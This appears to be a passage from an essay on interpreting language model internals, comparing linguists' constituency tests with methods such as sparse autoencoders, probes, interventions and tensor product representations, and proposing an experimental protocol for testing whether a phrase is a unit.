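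Sparsity explains part of the problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two entries to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one, though it has no entry for blue itself. Both describe every coloured shape perfectly, but the nine-entry dictionary is sparser, so training favours it if there is room.

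The best reply is that the instability may only affect which directions are chosen within a stable region. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point, and checked whether each entry in one dictionary had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing four times as many unstable entries as stable ones still did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable entries also tended to respond to spelling, such as fragments of words, whereas the stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

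The unstable entries weren't random either, since directions that summarised them in one dictionary also summarised those in the others well. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example. They created 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them in a single plane, and made each activation the sum of eight directions. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly. The entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane. The circle of weekdays similarly lies in a fixed plane whose two axes are arbitrary.

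This is a good reason to test subspaces as well as single directions, but the unstable region in GPT-2 is far too big to be a unit in the sense that *the customers* is one. Its effective number of dimensions is 59–65% of the total, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. Stability across random starts also doesn't establish uniqueness, because an entry found in every dictionary of one size may still split in a larger dictionary.

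### No judgement of unacceptability

A speaker who reads *Off the, drunks would put customers* can tell that something is wrong, but a network produces no comparable signal when an edit damages an activation. Each layer multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, and a final step called softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two possible tokens, scores of 3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the damage changes the scores to 0.03 and 0.01, the probabilities become 0.505 and 0.495. An undamaged model could give the same probabilities for an ambiguous text.

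The experimenter therefore has to choose what to measure and how much change counts as success. The result can depend on that choice. Intervening on the disputed direction in GPT-2's MLP, for example, weakened the preference for the right name but rarely changed the answer. Hu and colleagues base their principles on this dependence on measurement, and cite evidence that activation patching results vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output.

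Even deciding whether two features are the same requires a threshold. Leask and colleagues required a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 but only 0.4 for Gemma 2, values they chose after exploring the data. Directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46° apart. That is much closer than chance, since random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but it is an odd standard for calling two features the same. Suppose *blue* is (1, 0), *square* is (0, 1), and the entry for *blue square* points halfway between them. Its similarity to each is 0.71, so it counts as a match for both.

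Linguists have thresholds too, because speakers find some sentences doubtful and the linguist has to decide how to treat them. But the speaker's reaction doesn't depend on the linguist's theory, whereas the experimenter often chooses the measure with a hypothesis in mind. Reporting results for a range of thresholds helps. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised theirs, the share of stable entries fell for every kind of autoencoder they compared, but the broad ranking of the kinds stayed the same.

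Another remedy is to use a task with its own rules. In the board game Othello, the rules determine which moves are legal regardless of the experimenter's judgment, much as grammar determines which sentences are acceptable to speakers. The experimenter still needs a threshold, because the model gives every square some probability. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, count a move as predicted if its probability is above 0.01. This choice is fairly harmless, since a model that divides its probability evenly among ten legal moves gives each of them 0.1. Most uses of language have no such rules, although arithmetic and grammatical agreement come close.

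### Overlap and degree

Directions can partly overlap, which phrases in a syntax tree can't do. For example, the direction for *blue square* overlaps with those for *blue* and *square*, and the direction for *blue* also overlaps with the one for *blue circle*. Leask and colleagues found real cases in which an entry in a larger dictionary was similar to several entries in a smaller one. A diagram of these relations would be a network of crossing lines instead of a tree.

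Linguists also find discontinuous groups and sentences with more than one bracketing, so this difference is less serious than it looks. A candidate in a model may involve several tokens and layers, but this isn't a problem if the experimenter can specify all of its locations and edit them together. Constituent surgery does this when it changes a word in the activations of every later token.

Differences of degree are harder to fit into the analogy. A direction can be present at any strength, but a phrase like *the customers* can't be 40% present in a sentence, even if a speaker is unsure whether it is a constituent. Suppose a model has read *The guy caught the rat with a* and the next word could be *scar* or *trap*. The model could store 0.6 times the vector for one reading plus 0.4 times the vector for the other, and we wouldn't have to call either reading the constituent structure at that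 point.

McCoy and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing tasks in which each concept is either fully present or absent. They note that in other settings a vector's strength might correspond to the model's confidence. Each concept would then still be either present or absent, and only the model's confidence about it would vary. This is plausible for ambiguous sentences, but it wouldn't help with a property like sentiment, because a text can be only slightly positive without any uncertainty.

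### The dispute over real constituents

All of this assumes that a vector can have constituents, which philosophers have disputed since the 1980s. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared two machines that infer A from A&B. One writes P on its tape whenever a string of the form P&Q appears there. The other is a small network in which activity at a node labelled "A&B" causes activity at a node labelled "A". On the tape, the symbol for A is literally a part of the symbol for A&B. The network's nodes are linked only as cause and effect, and changing their labels would not affect how the network runs.

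Fodor and Pylyshyn called tape-based machines Classical and networks Connectionist. A Classical system must have complex representations whose parts are themselves representations, and processes that respond to how those parts are arranged. These conditions matter because they could explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. It is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

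Spreading a representation over many numbers doesn't give it constituents, because a single number may represent nothing on its own. A concept that consists of smaller features doesn't necessarily have constituents either. For example, *has a handle* may belong to the meaning of *cup*, but it isn't a part of the symbol CUP in the way that *Mary* is a part of *John loves Mary*. The same objection applies to the meta-autoencoder. *Scientist* and *Germany* describe Einstein, but they aren't constituents of *Einstein*. Vector addition doesn't distinguish properties from constituents, because a list of properties and the words of a sentence can both be represented as sums.

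Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered representing *John loves Mary* as a set of features such as John-subject, loves and Mary-object. They objected that some subsets, such as John-subject with Mary-object, are not constituents. They gave John-subject with loves as another example, although Jacobson would accept *John loves* as a constituent. The problem is worse for longer sentences, because *John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally* has the same features as *John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary*. One could add features such as "John as the one who loves Mary", but then the number of features would approach the number of sentences.

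#### Smolensky's answer and the reply

Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations in 1990. They avoid most of this explosion because a general rule produces the vector for each combination. With 1,000 words and 10 roles, 1,010 vectors are enough to produce all 10,000 combinations. The roles still have to distinguish the subject of *loves* from the subject of *hates*, or *John* and *Bill* will get the same role.

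In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) object that the parts of a tensor product are not present when the whole is. Every time someone writes *cats chase dogs*, they also write *cats*. In the earlier example without the verb, the vector for the sentence was the sum [4, 2, 3, −1], and one of its parts, the vector for *cats* as subject, was [3, 3, 1, 1]. A network that holds the sum doesn't also hold that part. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the part can't cause anything, because only the sum is present.

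The sum also divides in other ways, which makes the objection stronger than it may seem. The role vectors in the example were (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object, which gave (3, 1) for *cats* and (1, 2) for *dogs*. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the roles, the same four numbers divide into the fillers (4, 3) and (2, −1), which are the sum and difference of the two animals' vectors. Nothing in the sentence's vector makes *cats* and *dogs* its real parts rather than their sum and difference.

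The use of *cats* and *dogs* in other sentences favours them as fillers. With 77 animals, the original roles need 77 filler vectors, while the alternative roles need a different sum for nearly every one of the 2,926 pairs of animals. Jacobson argues that grammatical categories belong in the grammar because they simplify the whole system. The same reasoning supports treating *cats* as a unit, but it doesn't make *cats* physically present in the sum, so Fodor and McLaughlin could accept it without giving up their objection.

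#### Van Gelder's distinction

Tim van Gelder responded by denying that parts have to be present. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) and later work, he distinguishes two kinds of composition. In concatenative composition, the whole contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional composition requires only a general and reliable way to build the whole from its parts and to recover the parts from it.

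Gödel numbering, a technique from logic, is a clear case of functional composition. Let *cats* be 1, *chase* 2 and *dogs* 3, and use these numbers as powers of 2, 3 and 5:

*cats chase dogs* = 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250

*dogs chase cats* = 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360

The digits of 2,250 don't contain *dogs*, but 2,250 is divisible by 5 exactly three times, so the third word must be number 3, *dogs*. Tensor products work the same way if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding then recovers every word exactly.

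This shows that there is an alternative to concatenation, but not that the alternative explains as much. A system may have to unpack 2,250 before it can use the fact that *dogs* is the object, and the explanation of its behaviour might then depend on the unpacked symbols. Neural networks differ because they can often operate on the sum directly. A weighted sum of the four numbers in [4, 2, 3, −1] can depend on the subject alone, without a separate step to write out *cats*.

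In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the counterexamples from Smolensky and van Gelder do not refute their conclusion. By 1994, researchers had proposed several networks to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

#### What vector edits settle

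One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints in 1988 was that the labels on a network don't affect how it runs. The edits to language models answer this complaint. When McCoy and colleagues edit activations to move *polite*, the output changes as their filler–role description predicts, so the description captures something that affects the model's behaviour. The formula also works for missing combinations in every task except arithmetic, which is evidence against primitive features like John-subject.

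The edits also show a good approximation of functional composition, since researchers can build an activation from its fillers and roles and recover the fillers from an activation. But van Gelder's opponents denied that such a system would have real constituents, not that it was possible, and no edit can settle that. Subtracting [3, 3, 1, 1] from the activation [4, 2, 3, −1] works whether or not [3, 3, 1, 1] was present as a separate thing. Similarly, a push towards the north-east has an eastward component that a westward push can cancel, although nobody pushed east. One can reasonably call that component a cause, but this is a claim about causes in general, and experiments on language models won't decide it.

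If an activation is a sum of filler–role pairs, an experimenter can subtract any group of pairs. Removing *chase* and *dogs*, which form a verb phrase, is no easier than removing *cats* and *dogs*, which don't form a phrase. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about subsets, and it is another reason to doubt that moving a phrase word by word shows that the phrase is a unit.

The edits also don't show whether a language model implements a Classical system or replaces it. Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted that a network could implement one. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure they find as symbolic, which fits the view that the model implements a Classical system. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues instead that transformers combine distributed representations through a "fuzzy" kind of variable binding made possible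 by attention, and that this is more than a new way of running a Classical machine. A successful edit shows only that the output depends on the fillers and roles. To decide between these views, researchers would also have to know how later layers use them.

Finally, Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an explanation of why systematicity is necessary as a matter of natural law, not just a demonstration that a network can have it. Editing one trained model can't provide that explanation, because training on different text might have produced a model that handles *John loves Mary* but not *Mary loves John*. This standard may be too high. Hadley doubts that any existing connectionist system would meet it better than Smolensky's. A Classical machine could also have a rule that blocks *Mary loves John*, so it too needs a further assumption to guarantee systematicity.

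### Directions and shared structure in Othello

The same model can appear to contain a list of unrelated directions or a structured whole, depending on the probe. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts, without any description of the board. Earlier researchers still found that linear probes could read the state of each square from its activations. Each square has three possible states (empty, held by the player to move, or held by the opponent), so the 64 squares require 192 directions.

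Lee and colleagues trained one probe for the whole board. It learned a vector *r* for each square, a vector *f* for each of the three states, and a linear map that turns the activation into a grid of numbers *B*. The score for a state on a square is:

score = *r*ᵀ*Bf*

The squares are the roles and the states are the fillers. The probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. A standard method for compressing the 192 directions to the same number of parameters reached only 85%.

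Combining a square's vector with a state's vector from the new probe also gives the linear directions. With 64 numbers per square, these calculated directions matched the ordinary linear probes almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because 64 numbers per square are enough to store all 192 directions in another format. The match remained close with 56 numbers per square, which are too few to simply copy the directions, so the 192 directions must share some structure that a list of them doesn't show.

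The vectors for the squares also reflected the shape of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to that square's neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with random codes for the same board positions, these distances explained 24%. So part of the pattern comes from the game and the probe, but a good part comes from the model.

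Their interventions help less in deciding between the two descriptions. They edited the model's representation of the board, for example by changing a piece from one player to the other, and compared the model's predicted moves with the moves legal on the edited board. The errors were near zero, but edits with the ordinary linear directions did equally well. The experimenters also tried ten strengths for each edit on every test position, which makes success easier. They do not claim that OthelloGPT uses separate vectors for squares and states. One could test that claim by leaving some combinations of square and state out of the probe's training and checking whether the probe predicts them.

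### One structure behind several methods

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes more broadly that different interpretability methods each reveal part of the same underlying structure, a tensor product. Suppose the activation for a list of numbers is a sum of filler–role pairs, where each filler is a number and each role is its position. Subtracting the activation for 3, 1, 0 from the one for 3, 5, 0 cancels everything except the change from 1 to 5 in second place. Adding this difference to the activation for 2, 1, 7 gives the one for 2, 5, 7. Additive analogies, such as the relation between *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, would then follow from this structure.

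The paper derives four methods in this way, builds each one from a fitted formula, and compares it with the ordinary version.

| Method | What it would show of the structure | Result of the version built from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Additive analogy | The difference between two fillers in one role | As accurate as ordinary analogies, or more so |
| Linear probe | The filler in one role | About as accurate as trained probes |
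| Sparse autoencoder | A separate entry for each filler–role pair | Explains 96% of the variance on average, against 98% for ordinary trained ones |
| Activation patching | Replacement of one filler in a role | Effects correlate above 0.999 with ordinary patching |

If the argument is right, it explains one way autoencoder features can be real without being basic. The sentences in the paper have the form *the linguist will see the student*, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. An autoencoder with one entry for each word in each role needs 159 entries: 77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs. The formula needs only 82 fillers and 3 roles. The entries for *linguist* as subject and *linguist* as object look unrelated in the autoencoder's dictionary, but the formula gives them the same filler. This resembles the dictionary of blue squares, except that the formula multiplies the role by the filler instead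 of adding two properties.

The near-perfect correlation for patching shows that the formula captures the difference between *linguist* and *actor* well, but not that the whole activation is a tensor product. The formula explained over 60% of the variance in each language model's activations, leaving up to 40% unexplained. The constructed patch starts from a real activation and changes only the part that the formula predicts, so the unexplained part stays in place.

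Because the sentences all have the same form, a formula that fits them also can't show whether the roles depend on sentence structure or word order. In sentences like *the linguist will see the student*, the subject is always the second word and the object is always the last, so a role defined as "subject" and one defined as "second word" make the same predictions. The paired edits to *popular* do separate structure from word order.

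## How to weigh tests that disagree

A candidate unit in a model can pass one test and fail another, just as *put off* passes coordination and fails topicalization. In GPT-2, replacing one learned direction inside an MLP weakened the model's preference for the right name, but replacing the whole MLP activation did not. To decide which result to believe, a researcher has to know how each test can go wrong.

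| Test | What it measures | How a non-unit can pass | How a real unit can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether a classifier can read a property from the activations | The model never uses the information, or the probe works it out itself | The model stores the information in a form the probe can't read |
| Interchange intervention | Whether a part from another input changes the output as predicted | The edit activates a pathway that is normally dormant | The researcher replaces only a piece of the unit, or looks at the wrong token or layer |
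| Constituent surgery | Whether a calculated change of word or role has the predicted effect | Another description of the part predicts the same output | The researcher chose the wrong roles or edited too few tokens |
| Ablation | What the model loses without the part | The edit damages other computations | Later components make up for the loss |
| Joint edit | Whether two parts have separate effects | Neither part matters, so the interaction is zero | The scale of measurement creates an interaction |
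| Resampling a reasoning step | Whether the answers change when the step is missing | The continuations without the step differ in other ways too | The model works out the same result without writing it |

Probing and ablation can also mislead neuroscientists studying brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The silencing disturbed other circuits, which made the region seem more important to singing than it is.

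Some disagreements disappear when the claims are precise. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose three rungs are observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a particular case. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, that shows only that the layer contains information about refusal. If editing the layer also changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts, though other parts of the model may matter just as much. A candidate can pass the probe and fail the intervention without contradiction, because a model can contain information it doesn't use.

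### Explanations that carry over from linguistics

The idea of a one-way test carries over well to language models. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, and the difference shows only when someone brings a magnet near. A model may likewise contain a unit that a particular edit can't reveal. But how much a failed test counts against a unit depends on how often real units fail that test. For some tests on models, real units could rarely fail, and a failure would then count for more.

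It is harder to say when a model has several correct divisions. In Jacobson's grammar, *Lee loves bananas* has two bracketings with the same meaning. The equivalent condition for a model would be that two divisions predict the same result for every edit. Two choices of axes for one plane meet this condition if the experimenter always replaces the whole plane. A dictionary with an entry for *blue square* and one with separate entries for *blue* and *square* fail it, because only the second predicts anything about a combination that neither was trained on. The researcher should then run an edit that distinguishes them.

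Phillips's explanation, that tests disagree because some constituents are temporary, has the clearest counterpart in language models, where information about a subject moves from the subject's token to later ones as the model computes. It is also the easiest explanation to abuse, because a researcher can blame any failed test on having looked at the wrong layer. It deserves weight if the researcher predicted where the unit would appear, or found it by searching and then confirmed the location on new sentences. Otherwise, Osborne's explanation that the test failed because the candidate isn't a unit is at least as good.

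### The charge of opportunism

With this many tests and excuses, a researcher could defend almost any candidate. The linguist William Croft accused syntacticians of "methodological opportunism", trusting a test when it supports their analysis and dropping it when it doesn't. His argument mainly concerns categories such as noun and verb. Different constructions pick out different sets of words, and Croft sees no principle, fixed in advance, for deciding which ones should define a category.

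The dispute came up again in December 2020, when Adam Tallman asked a linguistics mailing list how diagnostic tests differ from discovery procedures, the step-by-step methods for extracting a grammar from data. Tallman quoted a review in which Pieter Seuren dismisses Croft's problem as an old one. According to Seuren, linguists gave up discovery procedures for this reason, and now posit categories and check whether the whole analysis gives the right results by agreed criteria. Croft (2020), in *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics*, replied with a passage from the book Seuren had reviewed, which says that the problem is more basic than the lack of a discovery procedure and that linguists' arguments for their theories contain "hidden fallacies which are largely unremarked upon".

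Seuren is right that linguists need no set method for arriving at a hypothesis, such as that *the clever doctor* is a unit. But his reply depends on linguists having agreed on the criteria, and Croft objects that they choose criteria case by case.

Croft's solution is to define each category relative to a particular construction. Aarts, a critic of this position, describes it as treating constructions as basic and deriving categories from them. In models, this would give separate "units for ablation" and "units for substitution", so the tests could no longer conflict. But success on one test would then give no reason to expect success on another, and a unit is useful to researchers mostly because it supports that expectation.

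### Many tests, and agreement by chance

Tallman and others try to remove the choice by applying every test they can and recording every result. Auderset, de Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Constituency and convergence in the Americas*, collected 463 results from 17 languages. For each language, a specialist arranges the parts of a sentence around the verb in numbered positions. Each test picks out a stretch of positions, such as 3 to 8, and two tests converge if they pick out the same stretch. Linguists usually apply most of these tests to words, but Auderset and colleagues argue that no clear line separates tests for words from tests for phrases.

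A test often splits into several when linguists apply it to a new language. One test is whether anything can interrupt a stretch, and the linguist has to specify what the interrupting item might be. Another is whether a stretch can stand alone as an utterance. In Duraznos Mixtec, words seem to have few parts if linguists go by the smallest stretch that passes, and many if they go by the largest. The database records both. Linguists can leave out a test they consider worthless, but only if they leave it out for every language.

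Ablation should also be counted as several tests. Zero, average and resample ablation, each with two ways of scoring the output, make six. If a non-unit has a 10% chance of passing each one, and the six are independent, it will pass at least one 47% of the time. A researcher who reports only the test it passed greatly overstates the evidence.

Convergence varied widely among the languages. In Cup'ik, almost half of the tests identified the same stretch, which covered 15 of 19 positions. In Chácobo and Hup, nearly every test identified a different stretch. Auderset and colleagues also checked whether some kinds of test agree with the others more often. They trained a classifier to predict, from the kind of test, how many tests would converge on a stretch. It was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 40.9% for always guessing the most common answer, which was that no other test agrees.

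So we have little reason to rank tests by reputation, at least if reliability means agreement with other tests. Agreement is a limited measure, because tests can agree on a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues found large differences between the English tests when they compared the results with linguists' trees.

The tests agreed more often about one end of a stretch than about the whole. For example, the left edges chosen by the interruption test correlated at 0.54 with those chosen by a test for fixed order, but over whole stretches, most correlations between kinds of test were negative. Two tests on a model might similarly agree about the layer where a unit first matters but disagree about its subspace. Recording the layer and the subspace separately would preserve that partial agreement.

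Tests sometimes agree by chance. Suppose the verb is fifth in a row of ten positions. A stretch that contains it can start in five places and end in six, so there are thirty such stretches. If every test picked one at random, at least two would pick the same stretch 30% of the time with five tests and 82% of the time with ten. In a 2021 study of Chácobo, Tallman therefore simulated how much agreement to expect by chance. The study tested the idea that grammatical tests converge on one kind of word and sound-based tests on another, and found no support for it. Auderset and colleagues left the same simulation for their full set of languages to future research, so some of the agreement they report may be accidental.

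Tests can also agree because of how they are defined. Linguists who study words ask whether anything can interrupt a string, and linguists who study phrases ask whether its parts can move apart. Auderset and colleagues concluded that these are the same test, so a string that passes both should be counted as passing only one.

### Combining two results

Bayes' rule gives a way to add up results from tests with different error rates:

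*P*(unit | pass) = *P*(unit) × *P*(pass | unit) / *P*(pass)

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of a researcher's candidates are real units. Units pass the first test 90% of the time, and non-units pass it 30% of the time. For the second test, the rates are 60% and 10%. With 1,000 candidates, these rates give the following counts.

| Result (invented rates) | Units | Non-units | Probability of being a unit |
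|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |
| Passes the first test | 180 | 240 | 0.43 |
| Passes both tests | 108 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Passes the first, fails the second | 72 | 216 | 0.25 |
| Fails the first test | 20 | 560 | 0.03 |

The first test, like English coordination in the experiments of Cao and colleagues, is most useful when a candidate fails it. The second is more useful when a candidate passes. Passing it multiplies the odds by 6, while failing it multiplies them by 0.44, a smaller change, because 40% of real units fail too. A candidate that passes the first test and fails the second ends up with a probability of 0.25, slightly above where it started. Treating the two results as a tie would be nearly right here, but only by luck. A candidate that fails the first test and passes the second would end up at 0.18.

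#### Tests that share a cause of error

The figure of 0.82 depends on the tests being independent, meaning that non-units that pass the first test are no more likely than other non-units to pass the second. Suppose instead that dormant pathways can make non-units pass both tests. The second test still passes 80 of the 800 non-units, but now all 80 are among the 240 that passed the first. The candidates that pass both tests are then 108 units and 80 non-units, so the probability that one of them is a unit is 0.57. Each test's error rates are unchanged, but the second result adds less because the non-units most likely to pass the second test had already passed the first.

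Running two DAS searches at neighbouring layers is close to running the same test twice, since both select directions for producing the predicted answer. Constituent surgery would add more than a second DAS search, because it fits its vectors to the activations and not to the answer. Ablation would also add more, because a dormant pathway contributes nothing when the model runs normally, so removing it should change little.

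### Earlier batteries and principles

In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick obtained mixed results from five image models. They made 18 classes of picture by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline, and gave each class an invented name. A *dax*, for example, has ovals in a horizontal row with clean outlines. They counted accuracy above 75% as high, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary.

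The first test was for groundedness, or whether the name depends on the right visual properties. The models named about 98% of pictures correctly. When 99% of the training pictures in each class shared a colour, the pretrained models still got about 75% right on pictures that broke the pattern, while guessing would get 5.6%.

The second was reusability. A detector for "vertical" trained only on ovals should also work on rectangles. Detectors with the least varied training were right about 75% of the time on new combinations, and those with more varied training did better. To test modularity, the experimenters removed layout information from a picture's vector. The layout detector's accuracy then fell to roughly chance, while the shape and outline detectors mostly kept working.

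All five models failed the causality test. Without layout information, a model should confuse a *dax* with a *slup*, which differs only in layout. It should still tell a *dax* from a *blick*, which has a different shape. But the classifier that named the pictures still got the layout right far more often than chance.

One explanation is that the models stored *dax* as a separate item alongside its properties, and the classifier used that item. Another is that the ablation didn't remove enough. It deleted only the most prominent linear direction for each property, and when the experimenters deleted more, accuracy fell on every property. Lovering and Pavlick also examined the models' earlier layers and found that the properties became readable before the names, as one would expect if the models built the names from the properties. But for most models, the detectors and the classifier made different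 mistakes on individual pictures until the final layer, so the question stayed open.

The failed causality test should count for more than a quarter of the total because it was the only one of the four tests that connected the internal concepts to the model's answers. Of the three passes, reusability and modularity both relied on the same kind of linear detector, so they share a source of error, and groundedness depends only on the answers.

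Hu and colleagues offer general principles instead of a fixed battery of tests. They ask researchers to consider the choice of object, the role of each part and how to measure it, and to check what stays the same when conditions change. In some studies they cite, a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent across training and model size, although the components carrying it out changed. If a candidate component does not reappear in a second model, the unit may therefore still exist there, carried out by different components. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to revise earlier answers, which is sensible as long as they test the revised hypothesis on new data.

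### Estimating the error rates

None of these principles gives the rates needed to apply Bayes' rule. Researchers could get those rates most directly from networks whose structure they already know, such as the three-number network with a dormant pathway.

McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to reverse lists of letters. One half of the network compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half writes the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies of the network got every test list right, so the vector must contain each letter and its position. But this doesn't establish how the network stores that information, because the experimenters didn't design the encoding.

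To count both kinds of error, a researcher could build three networks that encode the same sentences in different ways:

- The phrase network has one vector for *the clever doctor* and multiplies it by a role such as "subject".
- The word network has a vector for each word and multiplies it by that word's role, such as "adjective modifying the subject".
- The list network has an unrelated vector for every combination of a word and a role.

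McCoy and colleagues' method of predicting missing filler–role pairs should work no better than chance on the list network. If it succeeded anyway, that would be a false pass. McCoy and colleagues think real language models are unlikely to work like the list network, since they would need a separate vector for every combination, but the network is still useful for checking whether a test gives false passes.

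Built networks lack the noise and self-repair of trained language models, so error rates measured on them are probably too low. Using a range of rates is safer than using one number. In the earlier example, if non-units pass the second test 30% of the time instead of 10%, the probability that a candidate passing both tests is a unit falls from 0.82 to 0.60.

A researcher can estimate the rate of false passes in the language model itself by testing random subspaces. For a ten-dimensional candidate, this could mean drawing 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces at the same layer and counting how many pass. That comparison is fair if the candidate came from a theory, but too easy if it came from a search. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, a random ten-dimensional subspace captures on average only 1.3% of a direction's squared length, so almost anything that training produces will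 score higher. A direction found by DAS should be compared with directions that DAS finds when the labels are shuffled, or when the network has random parameters. Joshi and colleagues warn of a similar problem with automatic explanations of sparse autoencoder features, which can score well even on random structure.

### A protocol for *the clever doctor*

No one has yet run the experiment proposed here. It uses a task from McCoy and colleagues, in which the model puts a past-tense sentence into the present tense. Given *The clever doctor helped the lawyer*, the model should write *The clever doctor helps the lawyer*. The candidate unit is whatever the phrase *the clever doctor* contributes to the activations from the token *doctor* onwards.

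Edits to single words already work on sentences like this one. The question is whether the model also treats the whole phrase as a unit.

Before touching the language model, the researcher would fix the sentences, the layers, the score and the pass mark, and run every test on the three built networks. Half of the sentences would be for fitting vectors and choosing locations, and the other half for the results. There are five tests:

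1. **Substitution.** Replace the candidate with the matching part from *The tired nurse helped the lawyer*. The model should write *The tired nurse helps the lawyer*, with the same verb and object as before.
2. **Movement.** Fit a single vector to the phrase, leaving out every sentence in which it is the object. Use that vector to exchange the doctor and the lawyer. The model should write *The lawyer helps the clever doctor*.
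3. **Omission.** Set the candidate to its average value while holding later components at their normal outputs. The model should lose track of who helped but still write *helps the lawyer*.
4. **Joint edit.** Replace the doctor phrase and change *lawyer* to *judge* at once. Each change should have the same effect as it has alone.
5. **Cohesion.** Repeat the substitution at a lower strength, chosen so that each word changes in about half of the outputs. Count mixed results such as *the tired doctor* and *the clever nurse*.

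The fifth test is the only one that directly targets the difference between a phrase and a list of words. If *clever* and *doctor* change independently, half of the outputs should be mixed. If they belong to one item, mixed outputs should be rare. But neighbouring words might change together for other reasons, for instance because the model has already written *tired* when it chooses the noun. As a control, the researcher therefore changes *doctor helped* to *nurse thanked* in the same way. These words are also neighbours, but hardly any grammar treats them as a phrase. If *clever doctor* gives fewer mixed outputs than *doctor helped*, the test supports treating *clever doctor* as a phrase.

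The researcher would write down what each pattern means before seeing any results.

| Pattern of results | Meaning, stated beforehand |
|---|---|
| All five pass, with fewer mixed outputs than the control | The phrase is probably a unit at these tokens and layers |
| The first four pass, but mixed outputs are as common as in the control | The words are units, and the phrase is probably a list of them |
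| Substitution passes, but movement fails | The model may store the phrase together with its position, as one item |
| Substitution passes, but omission changes nothing | Another copy of the phrase may exist, so remove both before deciding |
| Substitution passes, but so do directions trained on shuffled labels | The pass is worthless, whatever the accuracy |
| All five fail, although the phrase network passes them | The phrase is probably not a unit at the places tested |
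| All five fail, and the phrase network fails them too | The tests don't work, and the results say nothing about the phrase |

The second row is the most likely outcome on present evidence. The phrase would still be real in that case, because the roles would still record which noun *clever* describes.

A pass in the first row would still cover only one task and one model. The researcher should repeat the tests with longer phrases, such as *the clever doctor from Leeds*, and with a second behaviour, such as answering *Who helped the lawyer?* If the same vector worked in both tasks, the two results would share fewer causes of error than two edits within one task. If the longer phrases fail, the report should still include the first pair of sentences, because omitting it would be the selection that Croft complained about.
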